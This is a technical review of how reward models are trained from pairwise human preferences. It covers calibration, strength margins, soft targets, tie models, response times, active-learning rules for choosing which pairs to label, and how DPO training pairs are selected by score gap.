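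Multiplying all the scores by a constant speeds up learning, but it also weakens the penalty and magnifies the reward model's errors along with its correct distinctions. Some algorithms divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, which removes the effect of a uniform scale. But if all the responses are nearly tied, this division turns tiny and perhaps random differences into large rewards.

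*Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) attributes much of the instability of a common reinforcement learning algorithm to unpredictable changes in the scale of the rewards. Its proposed replacement for the reward model was better calibrated and led to a policy with a higher win rate. The replacement also differed from an ordinary reward model in other ways, so the higher win rate may not be due to calibration alone.

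### What a strength rating could add

A choice between two responses shows only which one the judge thinks is better. When the true gap in quality is wide, judges almost always choose the same response, so their choices give little information about how wide it is. A judge can supply some of that information by also reporting how much better the response seems.

Suppose judges perceive the gap with logistic noise and use a six-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with cut-offs at perceived gaps of 0, ±1.5 and ±3 logits. The Fisher information about the true gap is then as follows.

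| True gap (logits) | Choice only | Six-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

When two responses are tied, rating how much better one is adds little information to a label that records only which is better. At a gap of 4 logits, the rating carries 11 times as much information as that label. The benefit shrinks again at 6 logits because most judges give the top rating, which has no upper limit and so doesn't distinguish among very large gaps. Even an infinitely fine scale could provide an information value of no more than 0.333 at any gap.

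The calculation assumes that all judges use the same known cut-offs. If one person's "slightly better" is another's "much better", part of the extra information in the labels is about the judges' cut-offs rather than the difference in quality between the responses.

### Margins and weights

Touvron and colleagues used strength ratings to train the reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta. They subtracted a margin *m* from the predicted gap in the loss:

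loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In the version with larger margins, *m* was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate on clearly separated pairs, and larger margins helped more. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit diminished as they scaled up.

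The margin also makes the scores overconfident. The next table shows the gap that fits best with unlimited labels, assuming that the true gaps equal the margins and that every label on a pair has the same rating.

| True gap and margin | Fitted gap (logits) | Agreement rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 3.86 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 5.95 | 95% | 99.7% |

For pairs far apart in quality, the fitted gap is close to the true gap plus the margin. The margin also does not solve the problem of separation, since there is still no finite gap that minimizes the loss when all the labels agree.

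A margin may also be unnecessary where the gap is already wide. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) set the margin from predicted preference strength instead of human ratings. Adding this margin to all the data improved the reward model, but it helped only slightly on the pairs with the strongest preferences. Combining it with soft labels, which replace the target probability of 100% with a lower one, worked much better on those pairs because the training loss no longer fell too quickly.

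Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the strength outside the logarithm instead:

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Here *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 is like including the pair three times. If all the labels on a pair have the same strength, the weight does not change the best-fitting gap for that pair, so this loss avoids the built-in overconfidence of the margin.

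They collected three to five judgments for each pair and trained reward models on 6,766 pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Some runs started from a version they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows the average score on RewardBench.

| Loss | From the original model | From the rating-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
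| Scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss came first in both columns, but only by about a point. Its advantage almost disappeared when they used the same three losses for DPO. The resulting policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with a margin of error of almost 3 points.

The best of these reward models, after a further adjustment to its weights, scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.7. The scaled loss does not prevent the scores from spreading out, which is why Wang and colleagues call Bradley-Terry reward models uncalibrated. They recommend models trained on ratings when a developer needs scores with a fixed meaning, for instance to discard every response below a threshold.

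### Do judges mean the same thing by "much better"?

Annotators agreed only moderately on strength in HelpSteer2-Preference, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.84 when Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Much of that increase is automatic, since they removed the judgments that disagreed. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to treat near ties.

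With a scaled loss on individual labels, a judge who tends to give extreme ratings has up to three times the influence of a cautious one. If seven judges find A slightly better and three find B much better, the weighted labels favour B by nine to seven. That could be the right result if the three noticed a serious error, but not if they just use stronger words.

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid comparing judges by using only the order of each judge's ratings. Their method, ResponseRank, takes several comparisons by the same judge and ranks them from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model so that the predicted gaps are likely to produce that ranking. If *s* is the predicted gap for a comparison, chosen minus rejected, the probability that it ranks first is

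e^s / (1 + sum of e^s over all the comparisons in the group).

The calculation then repeats for second place without the first-place comparison, and so on. The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. Always ranking it last trains the model to give the chosen response a higher score. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes e^s / (1 + e^s), the standard Bradley-Terry probability.

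They tested the method on MultiPref, where 227 crowdworkers had rated their preferences as slight or clear. Using these ratings within each worker's comparisons raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points and let the reward model match the standard method's benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs.

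Agreement among annotators measures the gap more directly than their stated strength of preference, but it costs more to collect. Using 30% fewer pairs does not offset the cost of labeling each one four times. The method makes most sense when a developer already has several labels per pair and would otherwise reduce them to a majority vote.

### Soft targets

The standard loss treats each label as if the chosen response should win every time. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), the method of Kim and colleagues, replaces that target with a preference rate based on the difference *m* between the two responses' ratings:

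target rate t = σ(γ · m)

loss = −t · log σ(g) − (1 − t) · log σ(−g).

Here *g* is the predicted gap, chosen minus rejected, and γ converts rating points into logits. The loss is lowest when *g* equals γm, so the best-fitting gap is always finite. If γ is one third, a response rated 10 should beat one rated 7 in 73% of comparisons and one rated 1 in 95%.

They trained Gemma and Llama models on UltraFeedback, which has ratings by GPT-4, and on SHP, which has Reddit votes. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback, the calibration error of the implicit reward was 0.097 with soft targets, compared with 0.198 with DPO. They measured this error on older datasets of human preferences, so the improvement extended beyond GPT-4's ratings.

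The policy's MT-Bench score also rose, from 7.40 to 7.53 on UltraFeedback and from 6.49 to 7.23 on SHP, where DPO had made the model worse than it was before training. In the third pass through UltraFeedback, DPO's predicted gaps on validation pairs grew sharply and its MT-Bench score fell. With soft targets, the gaps stayed moderate and the score rose.

For separate reward models, the results were positive but less consistent. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.3% to 74.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%. When the 2-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 responses, the MT-Bench score was 5.28 with soft targets and 5.16 without. With only 16 responses to choose from, the standard reward model did better, scoring 5.15 against 5.07. We would expect this pattern if soft targets mainly keep bad responses from getting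 extreme scores, since a larger search is more likely to find such responses.

A simpler method, label smoothing, gives every pair the same soft target. A target of 90% corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 logits, whether the responses are nearly tied or far apart in quality. In the same experiments, label smoothing lowered DPO's MT-Bench score to 7.12, which suggests that the benefit came from varying the target with how much the responses differ in quality.

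The main weakness of soft targets is that they require preference rates, and a 3-point difference between GPT-4's ratings is not a measured rate. Using one value of γ also assumes that a point means the same for poetry as for code. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, which hardly depends on the scale of the learned scores. To get calibrated scores, a developer could instead collect repeated human choices on a few hundred pairs and pick the γ that best predicts them.

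### Labels that allow ties

A tie label records that a judge saw little difference. The two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model are Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, and Davidson's, from 1970. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold δ:

P(A wins) = σ(d − δ), P(B wins) = σ(−d − δ), P(tie) = the remainder.

In the Davidson model, the three probabilities are in the proportions

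P(A wins) : P(tie) : P(B wins) = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2),

where ν sets how often ties occur. If we ignore the ties, the odds of A over B are still e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model. To train a reward model on either, the developer minimises the negative log-probability of the observed outcomes and fits δ or ν along with the scores.

Suppose a third of labels are ties when the true gap is zero, so δ is 0.69 and ν is 1.

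| True gap (logits) | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Information, forced choice | Information, Rao-Kupper | Information, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 15% | 24% | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 3% | 12% | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.040 |

Both models imply that a tie option roughly doubles the information when the gap is 4 logits, because an occasional tie helps to show that the gap is no wider. They differ when the two responses are almost equal in quality. Under Rao-Kupper, the option still adds information, because a judge who does choose must have perceived a clear difference. Under Davidson, it loses information, because a third of the judges withhold a choice that would have been as informative as anyone else's.

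Peirce's correct guesses at zero confidence are a reason to make annotators choose even when two responses are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues required a choice to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look for small differences. Their annotators still showed a consistent preference in slightly less than half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Tie labels are also ambiguous, since a judge may choose one because the responses are equally good, equally bad, too hard to compare or too long to read. As with ratings, judges may also have different thresholds for calling a tie.

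### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time a judge takes could indicate the size of the gap without asking the judge for anything more. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose users skip almost every product. Nearly all the choices are the same, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

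They use a diffusion model from psychology. The judge accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at an average speed *u*, the difference in quality. The judge decides when the total reaches +a (choose A) or −a (choose B). A larger *a* means a more cautious judge. The model gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au)),

mean decision time = (a/u) · tanh(au).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2au logits. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing this average by the mean decision time gives u/a, which equals the gap times a factor that depends on the judge's caution.

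Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Their method, which also uses response times, avoids this. Their variance formula, applied to a single pair, gives the number of labels needed for one unit of information about the pair's reward gap.

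| True gap (logits) | Agreement rate | Mean decision time (tie = 1) | Labels needed, choices only | Labels needed, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 57 | 8 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 405 | 12 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 22,000 | 20 |

Between 6 and 10 logits, the agreement rate hardly changes, but the decision time falls by 40%. At a tie, the times add nothing.

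These figures hold only if judges' choices and times follow the diffusion model and the developer can subtract the time spent on reading. Neither paper tests this on written answers. Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and times, including in their experiment with generated images, where an existing reward model supplied the true gaps. Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to people's choices and times in three datasets, then ran simulations from the fitted models. They warn that crowdworkers' attention can vary, which would make their times unreliable.

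Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from MultiPref. They used ResponseRank to learn from the order of the times, comparing only times from the same worker on texts of similar length. The times gave no useful signal. The workers had also been filling in ratings and reasons for their choice, which may have hidden how long they took to decide. For long answers, reading is likely to take much longer than deciding, and a judge who spots a fatal error in the last line will be slow even though the gap in quality is wide.

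## Algorithms that choose which pair to label

Strength ratings and response times get more information out of each pair. A developer can also use the reward model in training to pick more informative pairs. This approach, active learning, works in rounds:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels collected so far.
2. Score every candidate pair with a selection rule.
3. Have judges label the pairs with the highest scores.
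4. Add the new labels to the data and start again, until the budget runs out.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that random choice fits the same loop, with chance replacing the scores in step 2. It also warns that the loop may work less well if people decide in a way the fitted model can't represent. Most selection rules use the gap predicted by the model being trained, so its early mistakes influence which pairs it learns from next.

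### Four selection rules

Let g be the predicted gap between responses A and B, and p = σ(g) the predicted chance that a judge picks A.

Entropy sampling scores a pair by how unpredictable its label is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The score peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%, so this rule picks pairs that the model considers near ties.

The maximum difference rule scores each pair by |g| and picks the pairs with the widest gaps. Shen and colleagues explain that active learning sometimes uses this rule to find good examples rather than to classify every example correctly. That could suit a developer who mainly wants responses with high rewards.

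D-optimal design picks the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Adding one pair to the labels already collected raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log₂(1 + p(1 − p) s²),

where s is the standard error of the predicted gap. A large s means that the responses differ in features whose weights the model doesn't yet know well. Because wide gaps shrink p(1 − p), the rule tends to settle on moderate gaps between responses with varied features.

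Finding the best set of pairs exactly is impractical for a large pool. In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019) add one pair at a time, always choosing the one with the largest gain. They measure gain with a simpler formula that omits p(1 − p), and under that formula this method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. They processed over 100 million candidate pairs in less than an hour, instead of more than ten days, by reusing calculations shared between pairs.

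The fourth rule is expected information gain. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) calls it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and writes it as a difference between two entropies:

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Both averages run over all the weights that still fit the data, counting more plausible weights more heavily. The first entropy measures the uncertainty about the label. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the right weights were known, which comes from the judge's noise.

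Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that the judge prefers response A in each of two pairs. For the first pair, all plausible weights imply 50%. For the second, half imply 99% and half imply 1%. Entropy sampling scores both pairs at 1 bit. BALD scores the first at 0 and the second at 0.92 bits, because the judge will find the second choice easy whichever weights are right.

### The four rules on one set of pairs

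In this example, a reward model has to choose which pair to label next for the student who needs to answer a professor's email. It can compare a polite draft with any of four alternatives. The last three columns give the scores in bits, with each rule's choice in bold.

| Alternative to the polite draft | Predicted gap (logits) | Standard error | Entropy | D-optimal gain | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
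| The same draft with one word changed | 0.1 | 0.1 | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random characters | **8** | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A clearer but less polite draft | 1 | 1.5 | 0.84 | **0.53** | 0.22 |
| A refusal to help | 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.36 | **0.40** |

Each rule picks a different pair. Entropy sampling picks the two drafts that are practically the same, so the model would learn almost nothing from the label. The maximum difference rule picks the pair with random characters, but the model can already predict that label. D-optimal design picks the pair that involves a trade-off between clarity and politeness.

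The refusal has a large standard error because this model was trained on hardly any refusals. D-optimal design calculates p(1 − p) as if the predicted gap of 4 logits were correct, which would mean that 98% of judges would prefer the draft. BALD averages over all plausible gaps, which lowers the draft's predicted chance of being preferred to 82%, or 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The judge's noise accounts for 0.28 bits of that, leaving an expected information gain of 0.40 bits.

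As labels accumulate and standard errors shrink, BALD's score approaches half the D-optimal gain, so the two rules pick the same pairs. They differ most in the early rounds, when standard errors are largest.

### Eight rules on chatbot responses

Shen and colleagues tested versions of these four rules. For BALD they used BatchBALD, which scores the pairs in a batch together. They also tested four others. A past-aware D-optimal rule counts the information in earlier labels as well as in the new batch. A second rule ignores the predicted gap and maximises the determinant of Σ v vᵀ, where v is the feature difference. A coreset rule is meant to select a small set of pairs that would produce nearly the same model as the whole pool. The fourth, random choice, was the baseline.

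Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B generated the responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the rules chose from 20,000 random candidate pairs. The reward model being trained was a small network that took fixed embeddings of the prompt and response as input. The D-optimal rules used this network's last hidden layer as features.

With all three language models, both D-optimal rules outperformed the others on rank correlation and on the reward of the best of 500 responses. Their results also varied less between the five repeated runs. Shen and colleagues suggest that BatchBALD did worse because it needs prior assumptions about the whole network, whereas D-optimal design needs them only for the last layer.

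The D-optimal rules also did better with smaller batches, which let the model update its predictions more often. The other rules showed no clear trend across batch sizes from 125 to 1,000. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so small batches added little computing time. With human judges, the developer would also have to wait for each batch of labels.

Allowing pairs from different prompts improved most results for every rule, and entropy sampling gained the most. This is probably because nearly tied responses to different prompts usually differ a lot in content, so entropy sampling wastes fewer labels on almost identical responses.

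In a two-dimensional simulation, the true reward had two separate peaks, and each rule picked 200 comparisons per round from 1,000 random points. Entropy sampling paired points along contours of equal reward. The maximum difference rule compared a few extreme points with many others. The D-optimal rule compared many points with a few shared anchors, which helps place them all on one scale.

To choose a batch quickly, Shen and colleagues estimate, for each pair, how much the determinant of the whole pool would fall if that pair had slightly less weight, then take the pairs with the largest effect. This shortcut scores pairs separately, so it can select several near-copies of the same comparison. It worked well here, but a pool with many similar responses might need the one-at-a-time method.

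The main limitation is that the labels came from a reward model, which doesn't get tired or skip the end of a long answer. The experiment therefore cannot show how the rules compare when difficult pairs make human judges careless.

### When only the order matters

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimal design uses labels to reduce the wrong kind of uncertainty. They want a reward model that ranks the better response first in every pair in the pool. If the confidence interval for a pair's quality gap runs from 2 to 6 logits, it is already clear which response is better, and more labels would only refine the size of the gap. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 logits is much narrower, but it includes zero, so the order is still in doubt.

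Their greedy rule always labels the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |g|.

A positive value means the interval includes zero. With intervals of two standard errors on each side, the four candidates for the student's email score as follows: the changed word 0.1, the random characters −6, the clearer draft 2 and the refusal 4. The greedy rule therefore makes the same choice as BALD in this example.

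The rule favours near ties when the intervals are narrow, but wide intervals make it favour poorly understood pairs, almost regardless of their predicted gap. The formula behind Zhao and Jun's guarantees gives intervals wide enough to do this, with a half-width of 6.9 standard errors for 100 distinct pairs and a 5% chance of failure.

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs, each depending on a different feature, and the quality gap is 1 logit in 99 of them and 0.1 logits in the last. Finding the better response by majority vote with 95% confidence takes about 11 labels at a gap of 1 logit and 1,080 at 0.1 logits. The developer needs about 2,200 labels in total if they stop labelling each pair once its order is clear, but 108,000 if they give every pair the same number.

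Zhao and Jun prove a general version of this result for d such pairs, where the smallest gap is ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it spreads them almost evenly, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². D-optimal design would also spread its labels evenly here, since the determinant is largest when each feature gets the same number of labels.

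They also describe a more elaborate algorithm that allocates labels to minimise the largest ratio of standard error to gap. Ignoring fixed constants and logarithmic factors, the main term in its label count is at most 1.2 times the theoretical minimum when no gap is wider than 2 logits, 7 times when the limit is 4 logits and 51 times when it is 6.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's human comparisons, using fixed embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The rule chose 50 pairs at a time, and their existing human labels were then revealed. Over 50 runs, the model trained on these pairs predicted held-out labels more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen by entropy sampling, D-optimal design, two rules based on confidence intervals, or at random. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little, while entropy sampling started slowly and eventually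 almost caught up with the greedy rule.

According to Zhao and Jun, D-optimal design stalled because it does not use the labels it collects. But their formula for it includes p(1 − p), which depends on the model's current predictions and therefore on the labels. Their explanation works if most predicted quality gaps were small, since p(1 − p) would then be close to 0.25 for nearly every pair.

In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models then scored the picks. The greedy rule scored higher than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, but its advantage over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

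Zhao and Jun tested their more elaborate algorithm on artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs had gaps below 0.1 logits and all depended on the same combination of features. Entropy sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and left the model uncertain about many easy ones, so it did much worse than every other rule. Zhao and Jun's algorithm did best, but the test measured success by counting pairs whose predicted gap exceeded the estimated uncertainty, which is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve.

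### Why the two studies favour different rules

Shen and colleagues measure rank correlation and the reward of the top choice. To do well on both, a model needs reasonably accurate weights for every feature, which D-optimal design is meant to produce. Swapping two responses that are 0.1 logits apart hardly affects either measure. Zhao and Jun's theory treats that swap as a full error, which justifies collecting 1,080 labels to avoid it.

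The greedy rule stops labelling a pair once its order is clear, even if the gap could still be either 2 or 6 logits. This difference doesn't matter for choosing the better response, but in reinforcement learning it changes how strongly the policy favours one response over the other.

Zhao and Jun's results fit this explanation. The greedy rule had only a small lead over D-optimal design when they tested picking the best of eight new responses, which is closer to what Shen and colleagues measured. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies also used different candidate pairs and sources of labels.

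The choice between these methods depends on how the reward model will be used. A developer building a filter that chooses between two existing drafts could reasonably use the greedy rule, but one training a policy by reinforcement learning has more reason to use D-optimal design.

### Questions that people can answer

Pairs that an algorithm scores as informative can be very hard for people to judge. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the user's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot can halve the range by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but few people could tell those two speeds apart.

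Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular selection rule in robotics, gives its highest possible score to two identical options, and they replace it with expected information gain. Entropy sampling has the same flaw as volume removal, because a reward model always predicts a 50% chance that one of two identical responses will be preferred, and entropy is highest at 50%.

Under expected information gain, the best questions are easy for the judge to answer but hard for the model to predict. Comparing a response with random characters scores close to zero because the model can already predict the judge's answer.

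In four simulated tasks, expected information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. The reduction came mostly in the early questions.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in shuffled order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The test did not include random questions, so it shows that expected information gain beats volume removal but not how much it improves on choosing questions at random.

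The method assumes that judges follow the standard choice curve, so it treats a comparison as difficult only when the gap in quality is narrow. But two long answers can take ten minutes to compare even if one is much better. To account for this, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from each question's score and stop when no score exceeds its penalty. A developer could base the penalty on the length of the responses.

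### Pairing essays and images

Schools and exam boards used adaptive pairing before chatbot developers did. In adaptive comparative judgement, teachers see two pieces of student work and choose the better one. After each round, software estimates a score for every piece and pairs pieces with similar scores.

Choosing near ties makes more sense here than in reward modelling. The software gives each essay its own score and uses no features that would let one comparison improve the score estimates for other essays. The feature difference is therefore the same size for every pair, so how informative a comparison is depends mainly on p(1 − p), which is highest at a tie, and on how uncertain the two scores still are.

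*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) applies expected information gain to image and video quality. Its algorithm, ASAP, assumes Thurstone's Case V. For each candidate pair, ASAP calculates how much each outcome would change the estimated scores and weights each change by that outcome's predicted probability.

ASAP compared all pairs about equally often when the simulated items were all close in quality, and mostly compared neighbours when the items were spread out. With 200 simulated items and a moderate range of quality, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to reach a set accuracy, while the best earlier method needed 10,550. At five seconds per comparison, that saves almost five hours of work. ASAP also did best when Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated choices from the preference rates in existing human data on images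 and videos.

Choosing only the most informative pairs can leave some items with too few comparisons. ASAP avoids this by choosing each batch so that its pairs link all the items together, so every item is compared at least once. Without this constraint, ASAP compared some items much more often than others and its estimates were less accurate.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the best rule also depends on how noisy the judges are. The researchers simulated comparisons among 5 to 25 items and tried to recover the items' true order. They tested random choice, random choice without repeats, entropy sampling and three rules that look one comparison ahead. One of these three picks the pair expected to separate the items' scores most clearly, relative to the remaining uncertainty.

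Entropy sampling recovered the order best at low and moderate noise, but the separation rule did better at the highest noise level. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that, at that level, entropy sampling selects pairs whose outcomes are too noisy to be useful. Entropy sampling was still better at estimating the probability that each item holds each rank, so the choice of rule at high noise depends on the goal.

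The noise levels were fairly mild. Judges would pick the better of two random items about 90% of the time at the moderate level and about 81% at the highest. People comparing chatbot responses are often at least that inconsistent, so the result at the highest level is probably more relevant to reward models.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some outcomes with coin tosses. At moderate noise, the median error was almost the same with 30% coin tosses as with none. They suggest that mixing in random outcomes could reduce the number of human judgments needed, but a developer who knows which outcomes are coin tosses should leave them out, since they contain no information about quality.

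### Inflated reliability

Adaptive pairing can make scores look more reliable than they are. In one trial of adaptive comparative judgement, 54 judges compared 1,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils, and the scores had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a 2015 warning by Tom Bramley that the adaptive process itself inflates reliability figures.

The usual formula is

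reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores).

Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. After an essay wins its first comparison, the algorithm pairs it with other lucky winners. If it wins three of four comparisons against opponents with an estimated score of 0, the Bradley-Terry model scores it at 1.1 logits. If the opponents' estimated scores are 1 logit because of their own lucky wins, the same record gives it a score of 2.1 logits. The scores of unlucky essays fall in the same way, so the scores spread out even though the essays don't differ in quality.

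The formula treats this extra spread as real differences in quality. If the average squared standard error is 0.5 and the variance of the scores is 1, the reliability is 0.50. Multiplying all the scores by 1.5 raises the variance to 2.25 and the reliability to 0.78, without making the scores more accurate.

Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of the measure, which rose with accuracy in their simulations. But one of their selection rules chooses pairs to increase almost exactly this quantity, so a high value is weaker evidence of accuracy when a developer uses that rule.

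The confidence intervals in Zhao and Jun's proofs are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier labels. Their more elaborate algorithm therefore has judges relabel all the pairs from its main rounds, and fits the final model only to the new labels. The greedy rule skips this step, so it needs fewer labels, but its confidence intervals aren't guaranteed to be valid.

Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true scores even when an algorithm chooses pairs adaptively, as long as every pair keeps coming up. Pure entropy sampling did not meet this condition in their simulations. With 15 items, it compared only 49% of the possible pairs in 450 comparisons, although it still recovered the order well. Choosing one comparison in five at random raised the coverage to 72% with little or no loss of accuracy.

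Developers who use active learning for reward models should therefore set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing. If they test on pairs that the selection rule picked, the measured accuracy will partly reflect the size of the quality gaps in those pairs. It would be lower than on randomly chosen pairs with entropy sampling, and higher with the maximum difference rule.

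## Experiments that select language-model training pairs by gap

Developers of reward models use selection rules to choose which pairs judges should label next. Developers who train a language model directly with DPO usually have the labels already, often from an existing reward model, and choose which labelled pairs to train on. Their experiments seem to contradict each other. Some favour wide gaps, some favour wide gaps but not the widest available, and others favour small gaps.

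### Gaps measured by an outside scorer

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three gap sizes for training a model to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five responses per conversation turn, and GPT-4o-mini checked each response against each constraint.

When responses are scored by how many constraints they follow, the higher-scoring response can still break constraints that the other follows. For example, a response that follows constraints A to D beats one that follows D to F by one point, but it breaks E and F. Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) replaces every constraint that the chosen response breaks with its opposite, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The chosen response then follows every constraint, and the gap in this example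 grows from one point to five.

The researchers trained the model on 5,000 pairs of each gap size and tested it on two sets of multi-turn conversations.

| Gap (constraints) | SysBench, constraints followed | SysBench, turns with every constraint followed | Multi-IF, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.9% | 55.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 | 80.9% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
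| 3 or more | 83.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

On SysBench, a gap of 2 did about as well as a gap of 3 or more. With 2,500 turns in the test, the middle column has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the remaining differences in that column mean little. On Multi-IF, the widest gaps did slightly better. Huang, Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage of wide gaps to evaluator mistakes, much as Lin and colleagues did when they filtered reward-model data. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges one constraint, a pair with a gap of 1 may have no real difference, while a pair with a gap of 3 still has two real differences.

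In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested much wider gaps. Two Llama 3 8B models and two Mistral 7B models each wrote 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored them. For each prompt, the researchers took seven responses: the highest- and lowest-scoring, the one closest to the mean, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 policies from each of the four models, or 84 in total.

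Pairing a response at two standard deviations above the mean with one at two standard deviations below it usually worked best. The table shows a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. Before DPO, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest-scoring response chosen | Win rate, response 2 SD above the mean chosen |
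|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

Moving the rejected response up from the very bottom raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points. Beyond that, win rates varied little, from 47% to 51% for rejected responses anywhere between two standard deviations below the mean and the mean itself. With 805 test questions, each figure is uncertain by nearly 2 points. The exact position therefore matters less than avoiding both extremes.

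Choosing rejected responses that scored three or four standard deviations below the mean worked little better than choosing the lowest-scoring response, but the two methods probably often picked the same response. If each prompt's 200 scores were drawn from a normal distribution, only about one prompt in four would have a score at least three standard deviations below the mean.

Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but poor results, which Xiao and colleagues blame on overfitting. They argue that the extreme gap in ArmoRM scores saturates the loss, but the DPO loss is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, not ArmoRM's scores. A more likely explanation is that the worst of 200 responses is often obviously broken, so the policy can learn to tell it from the best one without learning much about ordinary answers.

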